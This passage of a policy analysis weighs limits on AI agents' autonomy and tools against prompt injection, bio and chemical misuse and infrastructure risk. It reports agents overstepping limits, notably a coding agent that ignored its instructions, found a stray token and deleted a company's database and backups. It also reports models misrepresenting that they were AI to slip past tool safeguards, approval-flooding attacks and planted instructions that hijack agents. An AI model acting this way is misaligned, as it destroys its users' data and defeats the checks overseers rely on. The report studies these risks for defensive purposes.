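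The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Goel's percentages are also based on only ten runs each, so the fall from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run. Still, his results suggest that removing something the task doesn't need, such as a stray password, barely reduces usefulness.

When Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden, it took away little of the agent's usefulness but also gave little protection. They ran it on *AgentDojo* (2024), a standard benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents exposed to planted instructions. AgentWarden always blocks shell commands, but someone who hijacks a banking agent needs only an ordinary payment, which the user wants the agent to be able to make. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate was 92.4% with or without AgentWarden.

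AgentDojo may also overstate how useful the stricter designs are. Li and colleagues found that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They describe CaMeL's usefulness on that benchmark as still high, although the figures in *AgentSys* suggest it is lower. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks that all require replanning and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in.

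Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it kept to its initial plan. With Progent, it was hard to set accurate policies for so many tools. Some filters that screened outside text for instructions brought usefulness close to zero.

The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend mainly on how predictable the work is. A firm that wants an agent to pay approved bills can restrict it tightly and lose little. It would lose much more by restricting an agent whose job is to investigate a problem and do whatever turns out to be necessary.

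### Approval by habit

Human approval is attractive for open-ended work because a person can judge a step that no rule covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this default stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that 93% of permission prompts were approved, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

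A better test is how often people block dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that testers in an Anthropic experiment blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline.

If these results hold up, having a person approve each command is a poor safeguard. Used alone, it would stop only about 14% of harmful actions, so e in the formula for risk reduction would be about 0.14. Having a person check whatever the automated reviewer let through would raise the share stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%, assuming the two make mistakes independently. Anthropic used its findings to justify making automated review the default for most of its subscribers, so an independent replication would be valuable. Testers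 may also be less careful than people protecting their own files.

Research from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

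An attacker can exploit this by flooding a user with requests. In simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding always worked when the number of prompts was unlimited, and still worked 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often, and about more important actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks some, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. Sandboxing also reduces approval prompts, by 84% in Claude Code according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But sandboxes take some upkeep because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

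Approval may work better for whole plans than for single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they read the plans. *Approve What, Exactly?* ran simulations that tied each approval to the exact effects of an action, and the agents completed all 97 AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so this shows that the burden on users can be small, but not that real people would pay attention. In the laboratory example, the manager and the finance office would each decide once per order, after seeing the item, quantity and price.

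Most commercial products have not reached this point. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five and found that users' only alternative to frequent permission prompts was often an automated reviewer they had little or no control over.

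## Would they reduce chemical and biological risks?

Limits on autonomy and tools would probably reduce the risk of a biological attack only modestly now. Most of what an AI model can contribute to a weapon is information, which a chatbot with no tools can supply. The limits may become more valuable as agents get better at operating biological software and laboratory robots. The first term to estimate in the formula s × c × e is s, the share of the harm that comes through the AI's own actions.

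### Which steps need an AI that acts?

An attacker has to get through five broad stages, and the AI's role differs at each.

| Stage | Could a person do it with advice alone? | What an agent with tools could add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes | Faster research and organisation |
| Design | Only with some expertise, because the specialised software is hard to use | Running the software for the person |
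| Acquiring materials | Yes, if suppliers accept the orders | Placing the orders, which suppliers can check in the same way |
| Production | Partly, since manual skill matters | Little in an ordinary laboratory, much more in an automated one |
| Use | Yes | Little |

An attacker has to complete every stage, so averaging the rows would give the wrong value for s. If the attacker can't get past one stage without an agent, withholding the agent's tools stops the whole attempt, even if advice is enough for the other four. This is the best argument for tool limits in biology, and for now it applies mainly to design.

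*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. AI may let less skilled people use existing biological techniques, and it may help sophisticated groups develop worse weapons than they otherwise could.

Tool limits leave gaps for both novices and sophisticated groups. A novice may not need a new design and may try to copy something already known. A sophisticated group has people who can run biological design software themselves or connect an open-weight model to it. The limits would do most against someone in between, who knows enough biology to want the software but not enough computing to operate it. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers fit that description.

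### How much does advice help a novice?

Early research on this question assessed written plans. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, asked teams playing attackers to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023. Those models are now more than three years old, and someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

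Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment in a laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading AI models along with the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The participants had no protocol to follow and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

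The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

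After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to estimate the uplift, the increase in a person's ability from having the AI. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, so AI might have made the novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three tasks would compound to nearly threefold, but the model's estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32. One reason may be that the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

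The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of the time, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

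The trial is especially useful for judging tool limits because it came close to measuring the effect of advice alone. The models explained things, and the participants did all the laboratory work by hand. The models ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, so such screening did not reduce the measured benefit. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in the result. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

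The models often gave the novices wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The novices also found manual technique hard to learn from text, which may be why both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models could fix the wrong answers fairly quickly, but the difficulty with manual technique seems likely to last longer, at least until a machine can do the work.

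The 1.42 figure is probably too low for current models. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 became available to them in August 2025, and the other models were older or only slightly newer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real-world risk. Users have also had another year to learn how to get good answers. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, which would have been an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong.

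Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models with added tools. They also supplied the laboratory and its materials, so they didn't test two difficult steps, setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials. A person who can grow cells in a well-stocked laboratory might still be unable to set one up.

Forecasters seem to have treated laboratory skill as one of several obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compared forecasts with the trial's results. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly reduced their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. They also predicted that if a future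 trial found a fivefold uplift, such an outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

### What do tools add to advice?

Biological design tools are programs that predict how proteins or genomes will behave, or propose new ones. Many are AI models trained on biological data. They have sped up drug and vaccine research. Most require specialised knowledge to use, but an AI agent could supply some of it.

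Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested how far this has already happened. They first asked agents based on seven language models which tool suited a given job. Many scored at or near 80% when the question described a function in isolation, but every model did worse when given a biological goal and left to work out what was needed. Even when the help consists of choosing a tool, much of it could reach a person as advice, because someone who learns the name of the right program can then look for instructions.

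The second part of the study tested whether agents could find their way around the code of two design tools and carry out basic operations. They often could, but most were inconsistent, and they frequently failed because they mishandled data. Supplying more biological detail didn't reliably improve the results, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. Lee and colleagues worked only on computers and did not check whether any design would function in a laboratory.

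Commercial models also refused many of the requests, or their filters blocked them, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. Where refusals work, tool limits prevent less additional harm. Refusals can also obstruct vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to study viral proteins.

An operator could stop its own agents from running design tools by not letting them execute code. A determined user might then ask the model for instructions and run the commands themselves. How much the limit reduces risk depends on how often people would fail at this, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

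A trial with three groups could measure the effect directly. One group would have the internet alone, the second would also have a chat model, and the third would have the same model with tools. Let A be the uplift in the second group and T the uplift in the third, both relative to the internet alone. If nobody could switch to a system that ignored the limit (c = 1), withholding tools would remove this share of the successes that AI had added:

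s × e = (T − A) / (T − 1)

If tools raised the uplift to T = 3, the share removed would be 1.58 / 2, or 79%, with A = 1.42, the estimate from the Hong trial. With A = 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, it would be only 19%. Existing evidence on advice is therefore too imprecise to determine the value of a tool limit, even if researchers knew exactly what an agent with tools could do. The formula also implies that a tool limit becomes less valuable as chat models get better at explaining, unless agents improve at least as fast. However, the formula measures success at laboratory tasks, which is only loosely related to the risk of an attack.

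Agents already do as well as specialists on some computer-based steps. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a comparison between AI models and PhD biologists with coding experience. The leading models matched or beat the biologists at well-documented procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that called for biological creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was widening access to certain technical steps but not yet automating the whole process.

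These tests probably show what agents can do more clearly than they show how much limiting agents would reduce risk. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that what such results mean depends on design choices that evaluators often leave unstated. An agent's score may depend as much on its tools, its time limit or the help built into the task as on the model itself. A high score also doesn't show that the person using the agent would have failed without it.

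Another way to restrict agents is to build the safeguard into the biological tool. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found this ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented that they were AI systems. Such a safeguard, like a written instruction, depends on the model's cooperation, while a limit in the harness requires only the operator's.

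### OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an agent that could carry out long research tasks, use a remote web browser, run code in a terminal and connect to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a model that rating. Under the company's safety policy, a model at this level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met this definition and applied the rating as a precaution.

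The product kept its tools, although according to the system card, its terminal had limited network access and OpenAI had expanded the controls used in its earlier Operator agent. But the biology safeguards in OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, mainly concerned content and users. They included training the model to refuse dangerous dual-use requests, always-on classifiers and monitors, and enforcement procedures. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* adds that SecureBio ran independent biological tests.

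This was a reasonable response if most of the danger came through advice, because removing the browser would not have blocked that. But it also let OpenAI keep a product that customers wanted, so the choice is weak evidence about which kind of safeguard reduces risk more.

Comparing the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model from the same family, gives a rough idea of what the tools added. Transformer reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one test of advanced biology, compared with 1.5 for o3. However, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, written by a critic of the companies' safety testing, describes the agent's performance as similar to that of past models such as o3. Both could be right if that test was an exception. The gap of two and a half questions could also be largely due to chance, and some of it could come from the agent's new model rather than its new tools.

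OpenAI's later ratings suggest that it did not regard the danger as specific to agents. It gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, a model in its GPT-5 release. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* also gives the rating to models released in August 2026 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If a model can receive the rating as a chatbot, removing its tools will not be enough to bring the risk back down.

### Automated and remote laboratories

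Tool limits could come to matter most at the production stage. The novices in the Hong trial had to learn manual skills that the models could only describe. In a cloud laboratory, automated equipment carries out experiments using instructions that customers send over the internet. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that such laboratories are greatly reducing the need for years of hands-on training. It suggests that within a decade AI could run research in them without human involvement.

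Connecting an agent to a cloud laboratory would therefore remove an obstacle that advice had left in place. In the formula for the three-group trial, T would rise while A stayed about the same, so the value of a tool limit would increase. One task in *ABC-Bench*, the test SecureBio used, was writing code for liquid-handling robots. An agent may thus be able to instruct laboratory equipment well before it can plan and complete a whole project.

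The danger can arise without a malicious customer. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that agents might coordinate biological work with so little human involvement that people would struggle to notice or interrupt harmful activity. Limits could work well here, because a pharmaceutical company would not want its own research agent to make something dangerous by mistake. The company might let the agent propose any experiment but run only those of an approved type, with a biologist reviewing the rest.

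A malicious customer would approve the experiment, so the laboratory has to run its own checks. It can confirm that customers are who they claim to be and belong to a real institution, and examine what they want to make. NTI argues that automated laboratories need safeguards designed for this purpose, because there may be no staff at the bench to notice something odd.

Checking customers has an advantage over limiting agents because the laboratory applies the same check whether an instruction came from a scientist, a restricted commercial agent or an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. But one laboratory with lax rules could attract the customers that others turned away, and a credentialed researcher with bad intentions might pass every check.

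The Frontier Model Forum recommends measures such as access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk work. It also suggests offering agents' biological tools to trusted users doing defensive research before releasing them more widely. Because no single message may look suspicious, it advises developers to look for warning signs across tool calls, code and data access. Developers would no longer see those signs if strict limits drove users to private systems, as some respondents to the 2024 survey feared.

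### Why chemistry is different

The harm from a chemical weapon is limited by how much of it somebody makes, whereas a small quantity of a pathogen can cause an epidemic if it spreads from person to person. Causing mass casualties with a chemical weapon would usually take large amounts of precursors (the chemicals used to make it) and equipment for handling them safely. Governments already control many of the important precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and to accept inspections.

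If no supplier will sell a controlled chemical, a person can't obtain it with either an AI's advice or an agent. An operator could stop an agent from buying chemicals with little inconvenience to most customers, but a person could still place the same order by hand. For large attacks, the checks on suppliers probably matter more than anything a developer does to the agent. For a small poisoning, precursor controls may be less of an obstacle, which would make advice the main concern.

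AI systems have been able to carry out some chemistry since 2023. ChemCrow connected the language model GPT-4 to chemistry software and made an insect repellent using a remote robotic laboratory. Coscientist, also based on GPT-4, planned well-known reactions and ran them on laboratory equipment. In ChemCrow's evaluation, expert chemists generally preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 without the tools. A similar comparison of a model with and without tools would be useful for biology. But ChemCrow's evaluation used legitimate chemistry tasks, and both the model and its tools are now old.

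Laboratory robots usually work with small volumes, so they are a less direct route to a chemical weapon than to a biological one, although small experiments could still help somebody develop a method. Therefore, s is probably lower for mass-casualty chemical attacks than for biological ones, and likely to rise more slowly. OpenAI's policy puts biology and chemistry in one category, and the 2024 survey grouped them with radiological and nuclear weapons as well. A single rating for a whole group may hide large differences in what tool limits could achieve.

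### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop some biological designs from being made. They can compare each requested sequence with sequences known to be dangerous and verify the customer's identity. Screening works the same way whether the order came from an agent, a person following a chatbot's advice or an expert who never used AI, so it can reduce harm in both s and 1 − s in the formula.

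Forecasts allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years, under the assumption that language models reached several hypothetical levels of capability.

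One of those hypothetical capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test measures skill in answering questions, so much of the additional 1.2 percentage points presumably comes through advice. In the earlier invented example of a risk dominated by advice (s = 0.3, c = 0.6, e = 0.7), a limit on tools removed 12.6% of the harm from AI. With the same values, a limit on tools would reduce the forecast annual risk by about 0.15 percentage points, from 1.5% to 1.35%.

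Screening would achieve the same reduction if it prevented one in ten of all the epidemics. If some of them would start with accidents, which screening might not affect, it would have to stop a larger share of deliberate attacks. Subtracting one median forecast from another is also a crude way to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Even so, screening doesn't have to be very effective to reduce the risk about as much as a tool limit that covers only part of the problem.

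Screening DNA orders works only if it is hard to avoid. In the United States, screening was still voluntary when two senators introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require companies to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the bill relies too heavily on similarity to known threats. An AI design tool might produce a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble any of them. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded screening detected some sequences that AI had reformulated, though screeners will need to keep adapting. Screening also can't stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA.

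RAND also recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If design tools can help an attacker create sequences that screeners don't recognise, keeping unvetted agents away from the riskiest tools would give screeners more time to improve their methods. The benefit would last only while similar tools were hard to get elsewhere, and many biological tools are already openly available.

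## Would they protect critical infrastructure?

Limits on autonomy and tool use can do a lot to protect power and water supplies from failures of the operators' own AI agents. They do much less to stop an attacker from using an agent to break in. An operator decides what its agent can reach and has good reason to control it, whereas an attacker will leave out any limit that gets in the way.

Utilities and factories depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue Model, which puts sensors and valves at level 0, the controllers that regulate them at level 1, supervision of the plant at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency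 (CISA) and partners in six other countries, places the typical uses of language models at levels 4 and 5, where the models sometimes use data exported from the plant. Predictive models, such as those that estimate when a machine will need repair, are more common at the lower levels.

If every plant kept to this pattern, a language-model agent that went wrong could damage a utility's records but not its pumps. However, CISA also reports that suppliers are building AI into control equipment, some of which may need an internet connection. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian cyber security agency ASD's ACSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. The office and the plant may not stay separate unless operators work to keep them so.

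### How text can steer a trusted agent

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that accepts a request as legitimate and uses its own authority to do something the requester has no right to do.

ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can therefore write to files on every company device. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs the insider could not have deleted directly, because the system checks only whether the agent has permission.

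Such damage can be hard to spot afterwards. In another scenario from the same guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the permitted actions of a trusted agent, so they trigger no alert.

An instruction planted in a document can steer an agent, as a person's request can. A utility's agent might read contractors' reports, equipment manuals and customers' complaints, all written by outsiders.

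Goel's token, which gives an agent only the rights of the employee who is asking, would have protected the firewall logs. It wouldn't help if an engineer asked the agent to summarize a contractor's report containing a planted instruction to slow a pump. The engineer has the right to change pump speeds, so the agent would have it too. To prevent this, the operator has to put some barrier between the text the agent reads and the machinery.

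### Proposing without executing

One such barrier is to let the agent propose a change but have a different component carry it out. ASD's ACSC recommends dividing the work among roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". At a utility, the Reader could extract facts from outside documents, the Orchestrator could use them to propose a change, and the Actuator could apply the change once it had passed checks. Only the Reader would see an instruction planted in those documents directly, and it would have no access to equipment.

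The protection depends on what passes between the roles. If the Reader passes on a free-text summary, the planted instruction may be included and steer the Orchestrator as well. A form with fixed fields, such as a pump number and a requested speed, leaves no room for an instruction, though the speed could still be wrong. Ordinary software can compare the speed with fixed limits before the Actuator applies it. CaMeL similarly lets outside text fill in a value but not add a step.

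The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderately risky actions, and also requiring a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents may provide less protection than it seems to, because the agents may make the same mistakes. If two reviewing agents each miss 10% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they run on the same model and read the same deceptive report, as many as 10% could get past both. A reviewer that saw the plant's sensor readings but not the contractor's report would be harder to fool in the same way.

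The agencies also want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, so that an agent can't exempt itself. For the same reason, they would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

### An example at a water plant

Suppose a plant pumps treated water into a tank that supplies a town. The utility wants an agent to predict pump failures and to save money by pumping when electricity is cheap. It could choose among four levels of access, with these invented details:

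| Access | What the agent may read | What it may propose | What needs approval | What a hijacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Copies of sensor data and repair records | Repairs | Every repair; staff do the work | Give bad advice or leak data |
| Propose-only | The same, plus current settings | Repairs, pump speeds and chemical doses | Every change | Put false proposals in front of staff |
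| Bounded | The same | The same | Every repair and dose, and pump speeds outside a narrow band | Run the pumps badly within the band |
| Full control | Live data from the whole plant | Anything | Nothing | Anything the equipment allows |

Read-only access protects the machinery best. CISA prefers that the plant's network push data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back in. Even a fully hijacked agent then can't send commands to a pump, but it could still advise staff to skip a repair. It could also leak any network diagrams the utility had given it, which CISA considers highly valuable to attackers.

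Read-only access also keeps much of the benefit. In a fictional assessment by CISA and its partners, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The AI doesn't need to control the generator for this, because staff have a month to act on a warning. Read-only access is less suitable for saving electricity, since somebody would have to work out and enter new pump speeds several times a day.

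With propose-only access, safety depends mostly on the person on duty. In an Anthropic experiment, testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A plant operator would have an easier task, perhaps reviewing only a few proposals a day, with gauges to check them against. Those gauges should take their readings straight from the sensors, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing but false summary. CISA also warns that AI can distract operators with false alarms, and that people who rely on it may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

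Bounded access works if the agent can do harm only slowly. Let M be the amount of water the tank can lose before the town runs short, and r the fastest loss per hour that the agent could cause within its permissions. The staff have M / r hours to respond. If they take up to d hours to notice a problem and a hours to take manual control, they can prevent the shortage when:

M / r > d + a

Suppose the tank can lose 500 cubic metres and the agent can slow the pumps enough to lose 50 cubic metres an hour. The staff then have ten hours, which is enough if they check a separate gauge every four hours and need one hour to take over. With full control, the agent could stop the pumps. If the tank then lost 400 cubic metres an hour, the staff would have only 75 minutes. The utility can also use the inequality to decide how wide to make the band. The agent should never be able to cause a loss of M /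 (d + a) or more, which is 100 cubic metres an hour in this case.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't alter the gauge, the band or the manual controls. It offers little reassurance about chemical dosing, because a harmful dose could reach customers before anybody noticed. A sensible operator would therefore require approval for every dosing change and add a separate device that caps the dose regardless of the command. CISA and its partners judge that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology.

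The same limits help with malfunctions. If the agent misread a sensor and slowed the pumps by mistake, the band would still give the staff ten hours.

### The PocketOS database

An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, shows how an agent can find access that its operator didn't know it had. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. A programming agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database in nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, so they were lost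 too.

Nobody had hijacked the agent, and its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. It ignored those instructions, according to a statement it generated later. That statement is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can generate a plausible explanation whatever the cause.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete storage. A narrower token would have prevented the accident, and separate backups would have made it much less serious.

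Railway's interface also required no confirmation. A prompt to type "DELETE" might not have helped, because the agent could have typed the word itself. A confirmation request has to reach a person through a channel the agent can't use. Watching the agent would not have been enough either, since nobody could have noticed the mistake and stepped in within nine seconds.

PocketOS eventually recovered its data. A water company might also recover its customer records, but it could not take back contaminated water that people had already drunk. Operators of physical systems therefore have more reason to check an AI's actions before they are carried out.

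### What the cyber agencies advise

Government cyber agencies published at least four sets of relevant advice between December 2025 and October 2026. CISA and its partners focus on the plant. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, to keep a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, and to negotiate with suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off.

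The guidance from ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes agencies, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, covers agents in any organisation. It is stricter about what agents should be used for, recommending them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never with broad or unrestricted access. Operators should give agents little autonomy at first, extend it as evaluations allow, and withdraw it after failures. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and a person should approve high-impact actions such as system resets or the deletion of critical records.

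Taken literally, the low-risk rule would exclude full control of the water plant and probably bounded control as well. But the same agencies observe that agents already support mission-critical work, so they seem to be advising many operators to use agents for less than they do now.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to begin by asking how much autonomy a system needs. For higher-risk uses, it recommends sandboxes, network connections that are closed by default, and only the access a task requires. It says operators should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. It also warns that agents may find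 weaknesses in the controls, so a sandbox should not be the only protection.

India's cyber agency, CERT-In, issued its advisory in October 2026 after AI developers told it that agents under test had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. According to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*, CERT-In wants developers to block all outbound connections that a test doesn't strictly need, and to do so in the network, not through instructions to the model. It also recommends least privilege for the agents that organisations run themselves. Atul Arya, who runs an AI services company, makes the same point about instructions in Financial Express' *CERT-In alert raises focus on agentic AI guardrails*: "An instruction to the model is not a control."

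All this advice supports enforcing limits outside the model, but it isn't evidence that the limits work. CISA describes its guidance as voluntary, and neither CISA nor ASD's ACSC compares failures between operators that followed the advice and those that didn't. ASD's ACSC acknowledges that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

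The agreement among agencies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them worked on both documents. Security companies, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the CISA guidance and sell products that help organisations follow such advice. Even so, much of the advice follows from the way agents work, as the water plant example shows, but nobody has yet measured how much it reduces accidents in real plants.

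CERT-In's advisory has the closest link to real events. The agents under test had used credentials left in public code and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions, and none of the affected organisations noticed. Narrower permissions would have blocked some of that access, though they would have done the same against a human intruder. The harm seems to have been modest. Government sources told the Press Trust of India that no significant organisations were involved and there were no major financial losses, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In alert on AI agents an early warning, no major financial loss* (2026).

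### When the attacker brings the agent

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* describes AI as having orchestrated the whole campaign, allegedly with minimal human involvement. Spies and saboteurs have different goals, but both have to get into a network and find their way around it, so an agent that can do this for a spy could also be useful to a saboteur.

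The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step network attack to measure how well agents do this kind of work alone. An agent finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and six of ten in May.

The apparent doubling could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May. If the true success rate had been 45% in both months, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The results are much stronger evidence that agents can complete such an attack than that they improve at this pace every month.

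Small changes in reliability have large effects over 32 steps. If each step had the same chance of success and the agent could not retry, it would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attacks, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. If security controls reduced the success rate to 90% per step, only about 3% of attacks would finish. Real agents can retry and look for other routes, so the controls would stop fewer attacks than this. The effect of small changes is still partly why several ordinary safeguards can be worth having even if each is imperfect. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise advises that effective security controls remain the best line of defence as AI uncovers more software flaws.

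An intruder who controls a company's business systems at levels 4 and 5 still has to cross into the plant's network and understand its equipment well enough to cause harm. AISI's 32-step results are therefore better evidence about intrusion than about the loss of a town's water. Attackers don't seem discouraged by the extra difficulty. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice to water companies from their sector's security information centre, warns that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems.

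Criminals already use agents. CERT-In found a campaign in which financially motivated criminals used publicly available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations. Mint reports that these tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who had only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

A water company could put every limit described above on its own agent without slowing these criminals down, because they choose their agent's tools, its credentials and how long it may work unsupervised. The company can only control what that agent finds, such as which systems are locked and which passwords are exposed.

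Anthropic had a chance to notice and stop the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but it would not have had that chance if they had run an open-weight model themselves. The hacking tools that CERT-In found are public, and criminals keep repackaging them, so a developer's limits would probably affect careless attackers more than determined ones.

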